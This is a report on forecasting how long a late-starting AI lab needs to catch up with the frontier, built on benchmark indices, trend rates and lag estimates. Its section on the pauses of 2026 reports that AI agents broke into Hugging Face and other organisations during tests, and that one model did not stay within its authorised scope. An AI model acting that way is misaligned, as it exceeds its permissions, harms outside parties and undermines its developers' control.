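# Forecasting how long a lab needs to build a competitive AGI, and how early a late starter must begin

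## What has to be forecast, and for whom

A late starter in artificial intelligence (AI) is a company or state project that starts or restarts when other labs are already at the frontier, the highest capability any lab has reached at that date. A forecast for such a project estimates how long it needs to produce a first general model and how much longer it needs to catch up with labs that keep improving theirs. The forecaster then compares the total with the time left until the expected arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. For example, a forecast might estimate when a lab funded today could match leaders such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and whether that would be soon enough.

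### Who needs the forecast

Founders and investors already have large sums at stake. Well-known researchers have been leaving the big technology companies to open their own labs, called "neolabs". Founders opened 29 of them in two years and raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35% have released a commercial product, according to figures from The Economist cited in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026).

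*The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, an essay by the forecasting company FutureSearch, forecasts when six of these labs will have a frontier model. In the essay, a model counts as frontier if it ranks in the top five of a recognised index or, for a lab that publishes nothing, if reporting and independent experts credibly place it in that class.

| Lab (founder) | Founding | First frontier model, median forecast | 10th to 90th percentile | Years from founding to median |
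|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (Sutskever) | June 2024 | April 2031 | Nov 2027 to July 2039 | 6.8 |
| Reflection AI (Laskin) | March 2024 | October 2031 | June 2028 to never | 7.6 |
| Thinking Machines Lab (Murati) | February 2025 | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 | 6.9 |
| Ineffable Intelligence (Silver) | late 2025 | October 2036 | Aug 2029 to never | about 11 |
| Discovery Loop (Dean) | August 2026 | January 2038 | June 2029 to never | 11.4 |
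| AMI Labs (LeCun) | late 2025 | June 2039 | Sept 2030 to never | about 13.5 |

The last column is simple subtraction, and it probably overstates the wait for a lab that has its money from the start. Safe Superintelligence received $5 billion of its roughly $8 billion only in July 2026, two years after it opened. Discovery Loop had not closed its first round when FutureSearch made the forecast; it has since raised $1.2 billion with a staff of 43, according to UA.News' *Startup co-founded by Google's former chief scientist raises $1.2 billion*. Ineffable and AMI also reject the large language models that today's leaders build on, so their progress may show up late on a leaderboard. The ranges are also very wide.

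FutureSearch concludes that anyone who backs a neolab is betting on slow progress, because if AGI arrives on the leading labs' own schedule, they will be the ones to build it. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI, would accept the arithmetic but not the premise that AGI will arrive on that schedule. He holds that large language models will not reach human-level intelligence, and if he is right, a thirteen-year project may still be in time. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when AGI will arrive and how it will be built.

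Governments face the same choice with public money. South Korea's science ministry plans to put 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) of equity into a frontier project in 2027 and will require matching private funds, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026). Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said officials had to decide whether to build a mid-tier model or one able to compete with the world's best, and whether to give more chips to competing companies or pool everything in one effort. The project will be measured against the leading Chinese open-source models. Those trail the American ones by up to nine months, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, so the project could meet its target and still be that far behind the American models.

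Some founders want to be at the frontier for the sake of safety. Safe Superintelligence declares "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning a system that surpasses people across a broad range of tasks, and intends to keep safety ahead of capability as it builds. Such a founder has a hard deadline, since a safe design finished two years after somebody else's AGI may come too late to matter. But a new lab at the frontier also adds competition. Singh cites Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and who argued that competition between developers could make it harder to prioritise safety.

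### How developers make a frontier model

The main input is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that a lab uses. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a leading and a following AI programme, divides compute among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. All three draw on the same chips, so a new lab that must earn revenue early has less compute left for training.

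Developers begin work on a model by collecting text, images and other material, removing duplicates and filtering out harmful content. In pre-training, they run this data through a neural network, a large web of numerical connections, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes mistakes. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

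Post-training turns the base model into something useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward for outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as a correct mathematical answer or working code. They alternate between this and testing until the results satisfy them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of the data, staff and compute for a leading system, from scratch, at hundreds of millions of dollars. The Korean plan exceeds that several times over, yet the 10,000 Nvidia chips it includes are at the very bottom of the report's range for pre-training. (They are of a new and faster generation, so the count alone understates them.)

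Much of a lab's effort goes into experiments that customers never see, because researchers have to test each new idea for a model's design in a series of runs before they can trust it in a large one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* names research costs as the main reason AI companies do not yet make a profit. It also says that followers may avoid some of these costs, because knowledge leaks out through gossip, staff moves and public information from which others can reconstruct an innovation.

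Testing before release also adds a delay. Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) warns that the February version may not have been the final one, and suggests that more thorough safety testing at American labs could hide about a month of their lead over Chinese labs. A follower that compares itself with released models is therefore looking at work the leader finished some time earlier.

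More money shortens only some parts of this sequence. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), Levin and Maas asked when a state could sprint to AGI with an effort like the Manhattan Project, which at its peak took about 0.4% of American GDP. Their answer depends on how far the problem can be divided into parts that people can work on at the same time. Spending even 40% of GDP in 1932 would probably not have produced a bomb by 1935, because nobody had yet divided the task into parts such as enrichment and metallurgy. Physicists had done so by 1942. Levin and Maas thought AI had probably not reached that point, partly because no AI lab had a multibillion-dollar annual budget. That is no longer true, as the sums above show.

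The point about division still applies to a single lab's schedule. A lab needs powered chips before it can pre-train a model, and a pre-trained model before it can start reinforcement learning. Another billion dollars can pay for a larger training run or more parallel experiments, but it can't change that order.

### Three standards of "competitive"

A lab might call itself competitive if it reaches AGI first, if it is close behind when AGI arrives, or if its model is good enough for some narrower purpose. The time needed differs greatly among these three standards.

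Gan's model makes the difference precise. In it a follower advances through its own research, at speed *a*, and through diffusion, the passage of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fraction *δ* of the capability gap *G* (a difference in score, not in time) in each period. If the leader advances at a steady speed *v*, the gap changes at the rate *v* − *a* − *δG*, and it settles where that rate is zero:

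*G\** = (*v* − *a*) / *δ*

A follower gains less from diffusion as it catches up, because it has less left to learn from the leader, and at parity it gains nothing. To pull ahead, the follower must progress faster through its own research than the leader does from all sources.

In an invented example, the leader gains 10 points a year and *δ* is 0.5 a year. A follower whose own research yields 6 points a year settles 8 points behind, which is nine to ten months of the leader's progress. To settle three months behind, or 2.5 points, it needs 8.75 points a year from its own research, and to be first it needs more than 10.

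In Gan's own scenario the follower is much weaker, doing research at about 13% of the leader's pace when the two are equally capable. The leader could cut capability research from 50% of its compute to roughly 1% without being overtaken. Gan bases the scenario's main targets on other people's judgments rather than estimates from real labs, so these figures illustrate a mechanism. The mechanism is plausible, and it means that a lab that plans to be first cannot rely on imitation.

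A more modest aim is to be close behind the leader when AGI arrives, but the value of this depends on how quickly AI then improves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a gradual view in which AI would take years to go from human level to substantially superhuman. A lab three months behind would then have nearly the same systems as the leader for most of that period. In Gan's faster scenario, the leader needs 18 months to get from a system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, and it covers the second half of that distance in the last three months. A lab three months behind would be only halfway when the leader finished. Because the same lag can be a minor handicap or a decisive one, forecasters who adopt a three-month standard should say which kind of progress they expect.

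A lab with a narrower purpose may have a fixed target, and so may not need to catch up with the frontier at all. A hospital system or a factory needs a model that does certain tasks, regardless of which lab is ahead, so a lab that serves such customers has finished once its model can do them. FutureSearch judges Thinking Machines the neolab most likely to become a great business without ever being at the frontier. The Korean ministry has also kept a separate track for industry-specific models.

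The deadline similarly depends on the definition of AGI. Levin and Maas require at least human level in *every* cognitive domain, which is stricter than "nearly all cognitive work" and implies a later deadline. Two forecasters who use different definitions can therefore agree about a lab's prospects in each calendar year and still disagree about whether it will be in time.

### Build time and catch-up time

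For a lab that aims to be close, the quantity to estimate is the lead time, or how long before AGI the project has to start:

**lead time = build time + catch-up time**

Build time runs from the funded start to the lab's first general model, and catch-up time runs from then until the lab is competitive. Planners tend to leave out catch-up time, which is needed because the leaders keep improving while the newcomer builds.

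A target set as a percentage of the best models' performance rises as those models improve, as South Korea found within about a year. In June 2025 it launched a contest for home-grown models meant to reach about 95% of the performance of the world's best. By the autumn of 2026 the ministry was planning the separate frontier programme. Ryu explained, in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*, that models had improved much faster since Mythos in April and "the gap has widened".

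First models from new labs have also been well short of competitive. Inkling, from Thinking Machines, entered Artificial Analysis's index of model performance in thirteenth place, with a score equivalent to about 25 on the current scale. Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 30 in October 2026, when the fifth-place model scored 54. Both labs had built a general model but still had nearly all of their catch-up time ahead of them.

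The calculation can use a hypothetical lab. It has all its funding on 1 January 2027 but must still order chips and hire people, and it aims to be no more than three months behind the frontier of released models. Real projects lose time before their funding is in place. Korea's science minister floated the frontier plan in July 2026, but applications must wait until the National Assembly settles the budget. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) gives March 2027 as the planned start. A government that counts from its first announcement would have to add those eight months to the lab's timeline.

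Suppose the invented lab takes 18 months to build a model as good as the best one on the market on the day the money arrived. On 1 July 2028 it is then 18 months behind the leaders. If it then moves at their pace, it stays 18 months behind. If it instead makes 1.5 months of frontier progress each calendar month, it gains half a month on them each month and needs 30 months to cut the lag from 18 months to 3. The lead time is therefore 48 months, and the lab becomes competitive on 1 January 2031. Backers who planned only for build time would have expected this two and a half years earlier.

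Every number in that example needs evidence. The forecaster first estimates how fast the leading labs are moving and how far the others lag behind them, and looks at how earlier late starters fared. The forecaster then draws up a build schedule that allows for what a newcomer can copy and for the chips it cannot get. These figures go into the catch-up calculation, which changes if the leaders' own AI speeds up their research. Finally, the forecaster subtracts the resulting lead time from a range of dates for AGI to find the latest a lab can start.

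## Measuring how fast the leading labs advance

A lab that needs years to reach the frontier has to know where the frontier will be by then, so it must first estimate how fast the leaders are advancing. Single benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, are poor guides because the best models soon answer nearly everything correctly. Epoch AI estimates that this takes one to three years. Two measures that cover a longer period are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and the time horizon, which tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete and is published by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own.

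### One score from many benchmarks

The ECI borrows from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assigns each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and links them in one equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly the score changes around that point. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A rise in capability from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The steeper benchmark therefore better separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty, but it stops being useful sooner.

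Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from the models' results on a set of benchmarks, which numbered 41 in June 2026. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, it can compare two models that have no test in common. The fit ignores release dates and computing budgets, so the method doesn't force newer models to score higher. Google DeepMind, one of the labs the index ranks, paid for the underlying paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), but Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent product.

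The scale has no natural unit. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between models are meaningful. It also refits the whole scale when new results come in, which changes the scores of old models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in one edition and 161.7 in a later one, while Meta's Muse Spark fell from 155.1 to 152.6. Shifts of that size equal about two months of frontier progress, so a forecaster should take the start and end points of a trend from the same edition.

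### The frontier's rate

Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In a later analysis starting in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning model, Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen at a steady 14 points a year, while the best models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year.

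The rate still depends on the dates chosen, as simple subtraction shows:

| Period | Best model at the start | Best model at the end | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to June 2026 | GPT-4, 126.2 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 11 |
| September 2024 to June 2026 | o1-mini, 136.6 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 15 |
| 11 December 2025 to 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | 18 |
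| 23 April to 3 September 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | GPT-6 Astra, 166 | 12 |
| November 2025 to November 2026, new method | Gemini 3 Pro, 153 | record score, 173 | 20 |

The third and fourth periods are consecutive and both 133 days long, yet one rate is 50% higher than the other. The score for GPT-6 Astra comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Another OpenAI model's score is about a point higher in that edition than before, so the slower period may have been even slower.

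The last row needs more care because Epoch AI replaced its fitting method with a Bayesian one on 4 November 2026. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, justifies the change by its better estimates of uncertainty. The record of 173 appears in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* entry as it stood in late November, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* names Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models that month. The record is seven points above GPT-6 Astra's 166 from eleven weeks earlier, but some of that gain may come from the new method. The *GPT-5.2* entry also gives new-method scores for a few models from late 2025, which are up to two points above their old ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 153 by the new method. The record is 20 points higher a year later, well above the 14 points a year of the longer trend. That is the best like-for-like figure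 for the past year, though it depends on scores at the very top of the scale, where the index is least reliable.

### How long the best model stays best

GPT-4 led the index for almost a year after its release in March 2023, a run that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a record. Between February 2024 and June 2026 the leader changed 17 times, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks.

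Those are changes in the leading model, and in many of them a lab replaced its own model. By a count from Epoch AI's dated scores, the leading *lab* changed only nine times in that period, and OpenAI led for about 80% of it. Its longest lead lasted seven months, from April to November 2025, while Google's two leads lasted 16 and 23 days. Some of the model changes may also be noise. GPT-5 Pro took the lead from GPT-5 by 0.3 points, and the 90% interval around its score is more than three points wide.

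If a new model continues to take the lead every seven weeks, about eleven will do so during the hypothetical lab's 18-month build. If the top score rises 14 points a year, a first model that only matches the best one available on the funding date will be 21 points behind when it is released, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The lab should therefore aim for the score it expects the best model to have when its own is released.

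One week at the top is also weak evidence that a newcomer has caught up for good. A safer test would be whether its next two or three models stay within the three-month limit.

### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, the leading labs stopped some of their work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. *Path to Astra* explains that OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests, paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models after further incidents. A few days later, Reuters reported that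 OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The interruption in releases was short. Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI, the new model scores 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on a test of professional workflows, at less than a third of the cost. Spending has not slowed either. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

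The measured trend doesn't show the pauses, which were probably too short to be visible in it. At 14 points a year, a two-week stop sets the frontier back about half a point, and losing two months sets it back little more than two points, while the 90% interval around GPT-5.5 Pro's score is six points wide. No model beat Claude Fable 5's record on the index from 9 June until the start of September, but this stretch began before any of the pauses. A halt in training may also affect releases only months later, so the September pause could still have an effect.

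A late starter gains time if a leading lab pauses training. If the leader instead withholds a finished model but continues its research, the best released models stop improving for a while and then improve sharply, so the late starter gains nothing lasting. The reports from September describe both kinds of pause, and outsiders can't tell how much research continued during them.

Outsiders can also miss an acceleration when a lab keeps models internal. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, METR used internal information to examine Anthropic's progress and found it was about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. He concedes that the public models alone would support a milder reading, with one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise little change in the rate. The past year's gain of 20 points is about 1.4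 times the older trend, near the bottom of METR's range.

### METR's time horizon

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time the task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A horizon of one hour means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, not that the model can run for an hour.

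METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60 minutes and GPT-5 214 minutes. Growth of this kind is multiplicative, so analysts describe it by its doubling time, and they have published several:

| Data behind the estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Growth in 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, models from 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months | 3 times | 4 times |
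| METR, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 11 times |
| UK AI Security Institute, 80% success | 4.2 months | 7 times | 12 times |
| METR, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 35 times |

Most of the disagreement comes from the date at which each fit starts. Models improved more slowly before 2023, so a fit that includes those years averages slow progress with fast. Epoch AI finds a break in the METR series in October 2024, after which the horizon grew 40% faster. The 89-day figure reflects that change, but it is based on fewer models over a shorter period, so a couple of unusually strong releases can shift it. The UK institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) uses a stricter horizon that requires success on 80% of attempts. Anthropic also puts the doubling time at roughly four months.

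Corrections to the method matter less. In March 2026 METR fixed an error that had inflated the time horizons of recent models, and the fix lowered them by up to 20%. That is about a third of one doubling, whereas horizons that double every 89 days double about eight times in two years.

METR put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its present set of tasks. Testers need plenty of tasks that the model fails about as often as it passes to locate the point of 50% success, and the set has too few tasks that take a person several days. Above 16 hours, the estimate depends mainly on the shape of the fitted curve, and a handful of passes or failures can change it a lot. The horizon therefore can't show whether the leaders sped up or slowed down in the autumn of 2026.

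The two measures provide a rough check on each other. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon. At 14 to 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months or slightly more. This agrees with the middle rows of the table and suggests that a doubling time of 89 days was somewhat fast for the period it covers. The conversion was approximate even at the ECI's launch, and nobody can recheck it for horizons above 16 hours.

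### Choosing a rate and projecting it

A forecaster has to decide how much history to fit. A window of a few months is too sensitive to short-term changes, and would have given 18 points a year in April 2026 but 12 that September. A longer window reduces this problem, but one that starts in 2023 includes a period before reasoning models, when labs improved their systems in a different way. The most defensible central estimate is 14 points a year, from a line that starts at the last clear break, in September 2024. The past year's rate of 20 points is a sensible fast case, because there are reasons to suspect a new acceleration but only a year of data for it.

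The choice between a general index and a task measure depends on what the lab wants to know. The ECI suits a lab that wants to compare itself with the leaders, because it covers nearly every lab's models and can score the newest ones. It hides differences between fields, though. Lee shows GPT-6 Astra ahead of every rival in mathematics, at 170, but behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, where Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. The index also can't show how close the frontier is to AGI. When Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work in November, none met its standard for employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. Task length is easier to relate to human work, and it would measure the distance to AGI better than the ECI if the tasks were longer and came from more fields.

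The invented lab can now set a target. To meet the three-month limit on 1 July 2028, its first model must match the frontier of 1 April 2028, 15 months after the funding date. Suppose that the record still stands at 173 when the money arrives:

- At 14 points a year, the target is 173 + 14 × 1.25 = 190.5.
- At 20 points a year, the target is 173 + 20 × 1.25 = 198.

The difference of 7.5 points is more than six months of progress at the slower rate. If a lab aims for 190.5 while the leaders advance at 20 points a year, the frontier will be at 203 when the lab releases its model, and the model will be seven and a half months behind instead of three.

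Saturated benchmarks make it hard to tell which projection is coming true. By Epoch AI's equation, a model at 190.5 should score 97.4% on WeirdML and a model at 198 should score 98.5%, while both should exceed 99.9% on ARC-AGI. A few faulty questions would be enough to hide differences this small. In late November, the best scores were already 100% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 97% on GPQA Diamond, a science test. The index can measure the frontier of 2028 only if somebody writes harder tests before then.

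Perfect scores cause a further problem, because in the equation a score of 100% implies infinite capability. Epoch AI avoids this by counting anything above 99.9% as 99.9%, but the estimate then depends on the chosen cap. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a score of 99.9% taken alone implies a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, but a cap of 99% would imply only 22. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) makes this objection to the new method. A model's other results dilute the effect, and Epoch AI only rates models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. But the newest models have the most near-perfect scores, so any distortion is likely to be largest at the frontier.

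Such an error would change both the projection's starting point and the recent rate. If the true record were 170, the past year's gain would be 17 points instead of 20. The targets for April 2028 under the two rates would then fall to 187.5 and about 191, and the gap between them would be half as large.

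## Measuring how far behind a lab is

The invented lab wants to be within three months of the frontier, so its backers need a way to measure that distance. Published estimates for a single model can differ by months. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, declared that China had caught up, and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated the gap at four months or more, with a median guess of six. scaling01 calculated about five months, but forecast that Moonshot would need almost nine months to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

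### Gap, lag and forward lag

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. One measure is the capability gap, the difference in score. The other two measure time. The lag is how long ago the frontier first reached the follower's current capability. The forward lag is how long after the leader the follower reaches a given capability, which a forecaster has to estimate while the follower has not yet reached it.

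From early test results, scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's ECI score at 155.5. Epoch AI had not scored Mythos Preview, so he converted a score from Anthropic's own version of the index and arrived at 161. The capability gap between the two models was therefore 5.5 points. In time, the comparison looks like this:

| ECI level | Frontier reached it | Moonshot reached it | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
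| 155.5 (Kimi K3) | between 5 February and 5 March 2026 | 16 July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 (lag) |
| 161 (Mythos Preview) | 7 April 2026 | 23 December 2026 (forecast) | 8.6 (forward lag) |

Both rows measure the time between the leader and the follower reaching the same level, but the lag is measured at Kimi K3's level and the forward lag at Mythos Preview's. If the leader and the follower improved at the same steady rate, the two figures would be equal. The frontier took about two months at most to get from Kimi K3's level to Mythos Preview's, while Moonshot, on its own trend of 13.8 points a year, would take more than five. The forward lag is therefore about three months longer than the lag.

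A planner who applied the five-month lag to Mythos Preview would have expected Moonshot to match it in mid-September, three months earlier than this forecast. The lag is measured from progress the follower has already matched, so it doesn't reflect any jump the leader has made since.

The forecast is also much less certain than the lag. scaling01 gives a 90% interval of 7.1 to 10.6 months, but this assumes that Mythos Preview's score is exactly 161, while the 90% interval for that score is 158 to 166. At Moonshot's pace, the forward lag would be about six months if the true score were 158 and about thirteen if it were 166. The forecast also depends on which trend is extended. The trend for Z.ai, another Beijing lab, gives 8.8 months, and the trend for the best Chinese models taken together gives 11.

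Later evidence suggests the forecast may have been too long. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on the Progress Index, a scale that the testing firm Artificial Analysis keeps constant over time. On this index, Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 had placed one point below Mythos Preview. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro to customers on 23 October, six and a half months after the Mythos announcement and before the start of scaling01's interval. But the Progress Index tends to place Moonshot closer to the frontier than the ECI does, so a proper test of the forecast would need an ECI score for K3.1 Pro.

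### How to calculate a lag

The forecaster first chooses a measure, and for Kimi K3 this choice mattered more than any other. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited rankings by Arena, an AI evaluator, in which Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 at front-end coding, so by that measure it had no lag. scaling01 found a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. More than half of that index's weight is on agent tasks and short coding problems, so he considers it a guide to everyday usefulness and prefers the ECI for general capability. On the Progress Index, the lag was 95 days, or about three months, when the model became available to download.

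A lab that wants to be near the frontier when AGI arrives should use the broad index, while a lab that sells a coding tool could reasonably use a coding test.

Next, the forecaster finds the first frontier model that scored at least as high as the follower on the same edition of the index. Labs release models at intervals, so the follower's score usually falls between two of them. Kimi K3, for example, scored just above GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and below GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. Counting from GPT-5.4 Pro gives a lag of 4.4 months, which is probably too short, while counting from GPT-5.3 Codex gives 5.3 months, which is too long. Interpolating between the two scores also gives 5.3 months, because Kimi K3 scored so close to GPT-5.3 Codex.

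A forecaster can instead fit one trend line to the leaders and another to the followers, then measure the gap in time between them. Using this method, scaling01 estimated that the Chinese frontier was 6.1 months behind. Trend lines are less sensitive to a single release and show whether the lag is growing, but they can miss a real change of pace. If Kimi K3 marked such a change, the 6.1-month estimate was too high. Reporting both results as a range, here 4.4 to 6.1 months, is better than choosing one.

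The result should also be dated, because a lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. That put Moonshot within a three-month limit on release day, but by 3 December the lag was 93 days, just over the limit. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, customers could use the model through Moonshot's own service from 23 October. Measured to that date, the lag was only 52 days.

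Moonshot released a major model about every three months in 2026. A lab on that schedule is on average a month and a half further behind than it is on its release days. To average three months behind, the invented lab must be about a month and a half behind at each release.

### Lags of individual companies

Epoch AI's dated scores allow the same calculation for several companies. For each company, the table shows the time between its best-scoring model in the May 2026 edition and the first frontier model to score at least as high.

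| Company and model | Release | ECI | First frontier model at that level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | none earlier | took the lead |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 156.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February 2026 | 1.8 months |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 155.1 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | 2.0 months |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
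| Z.ai, GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 8.0 months |

A lab's measured lag can change abruptly when it releases a model or when a score is revised. The day before Muse Spark came out, Meta's best scored model was Llama 4 Maverick from April 2025, which was almost 19 months behind. Epoch AI's later revision of Muse Spark's score would roughly double the model's lag at release. A forecaster should therefore treat differences of a month or two between companies as noise.

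### Why the published estimates differ

Most published estimates compare the best open-weight model with the best closed one, which customers can use only through its developer. Epoch AI calculated that open models trailed by an average of 3.5 months between January 2023 and October 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. From January to May 2026, the average was four months. This is only weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, because four months is within the earlier interval.

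Another method measures the lag on each benchmark separately. For each score, in steps of about 5%, the lag is the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 passed them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across 17 benchmarks and about 110 measurements, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions are not openly available.

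The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similarly long lag using both public and unpublished tests. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched GLM-5.2, released in June, to GPT-5.2, released the previous December, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks alone, GLM-5.2 was level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

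In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by four months on short cyber tasks that each test a specific skill. It trailed by almost seven months on simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself. The institute considers the longer figure weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also warns against applying any of these results to other capabilities.

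| Estimate | Follower | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | best open model | ECI | 3 to 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | best open model | ECI | 4, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | best open model | public | 4 to 6 |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | best open model | private | 8 to 10 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | five fields, partly unpublished | 8 |
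| CAISI, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | four fields, partly unpublished | 6 |
| UK AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 3 |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Progress Index | 6 |

These estimates don't agree on whether followers are catching up. UK AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so its newer figures suggest that the gap in cyber capability has shrunk. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. In February 2026, Lambert, in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, saw a steady lag of about six months and expected it to stay between six and nine. In December, Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, wrote that evaluations over the past year had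 consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones. A constant lag is a sensible default for a forecaster, since no trend appears in all the measures.

But a lab can stay the same number of months behind the frontier while the gap in capability grows. Three months of frontier progress added 2 points on the ECI before April 2024 and adds 5 at the past year's rate.

### Why eight points came to four months

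Epoch AI's figures for 2026 seem to contradict each other. It gives an average capability gap of 8 points and an average lag of four months, but at 15 points a year the gap should correspond to a longer lag:

8 points ÷ 15 points a year = 0.53 years = 6.4 months

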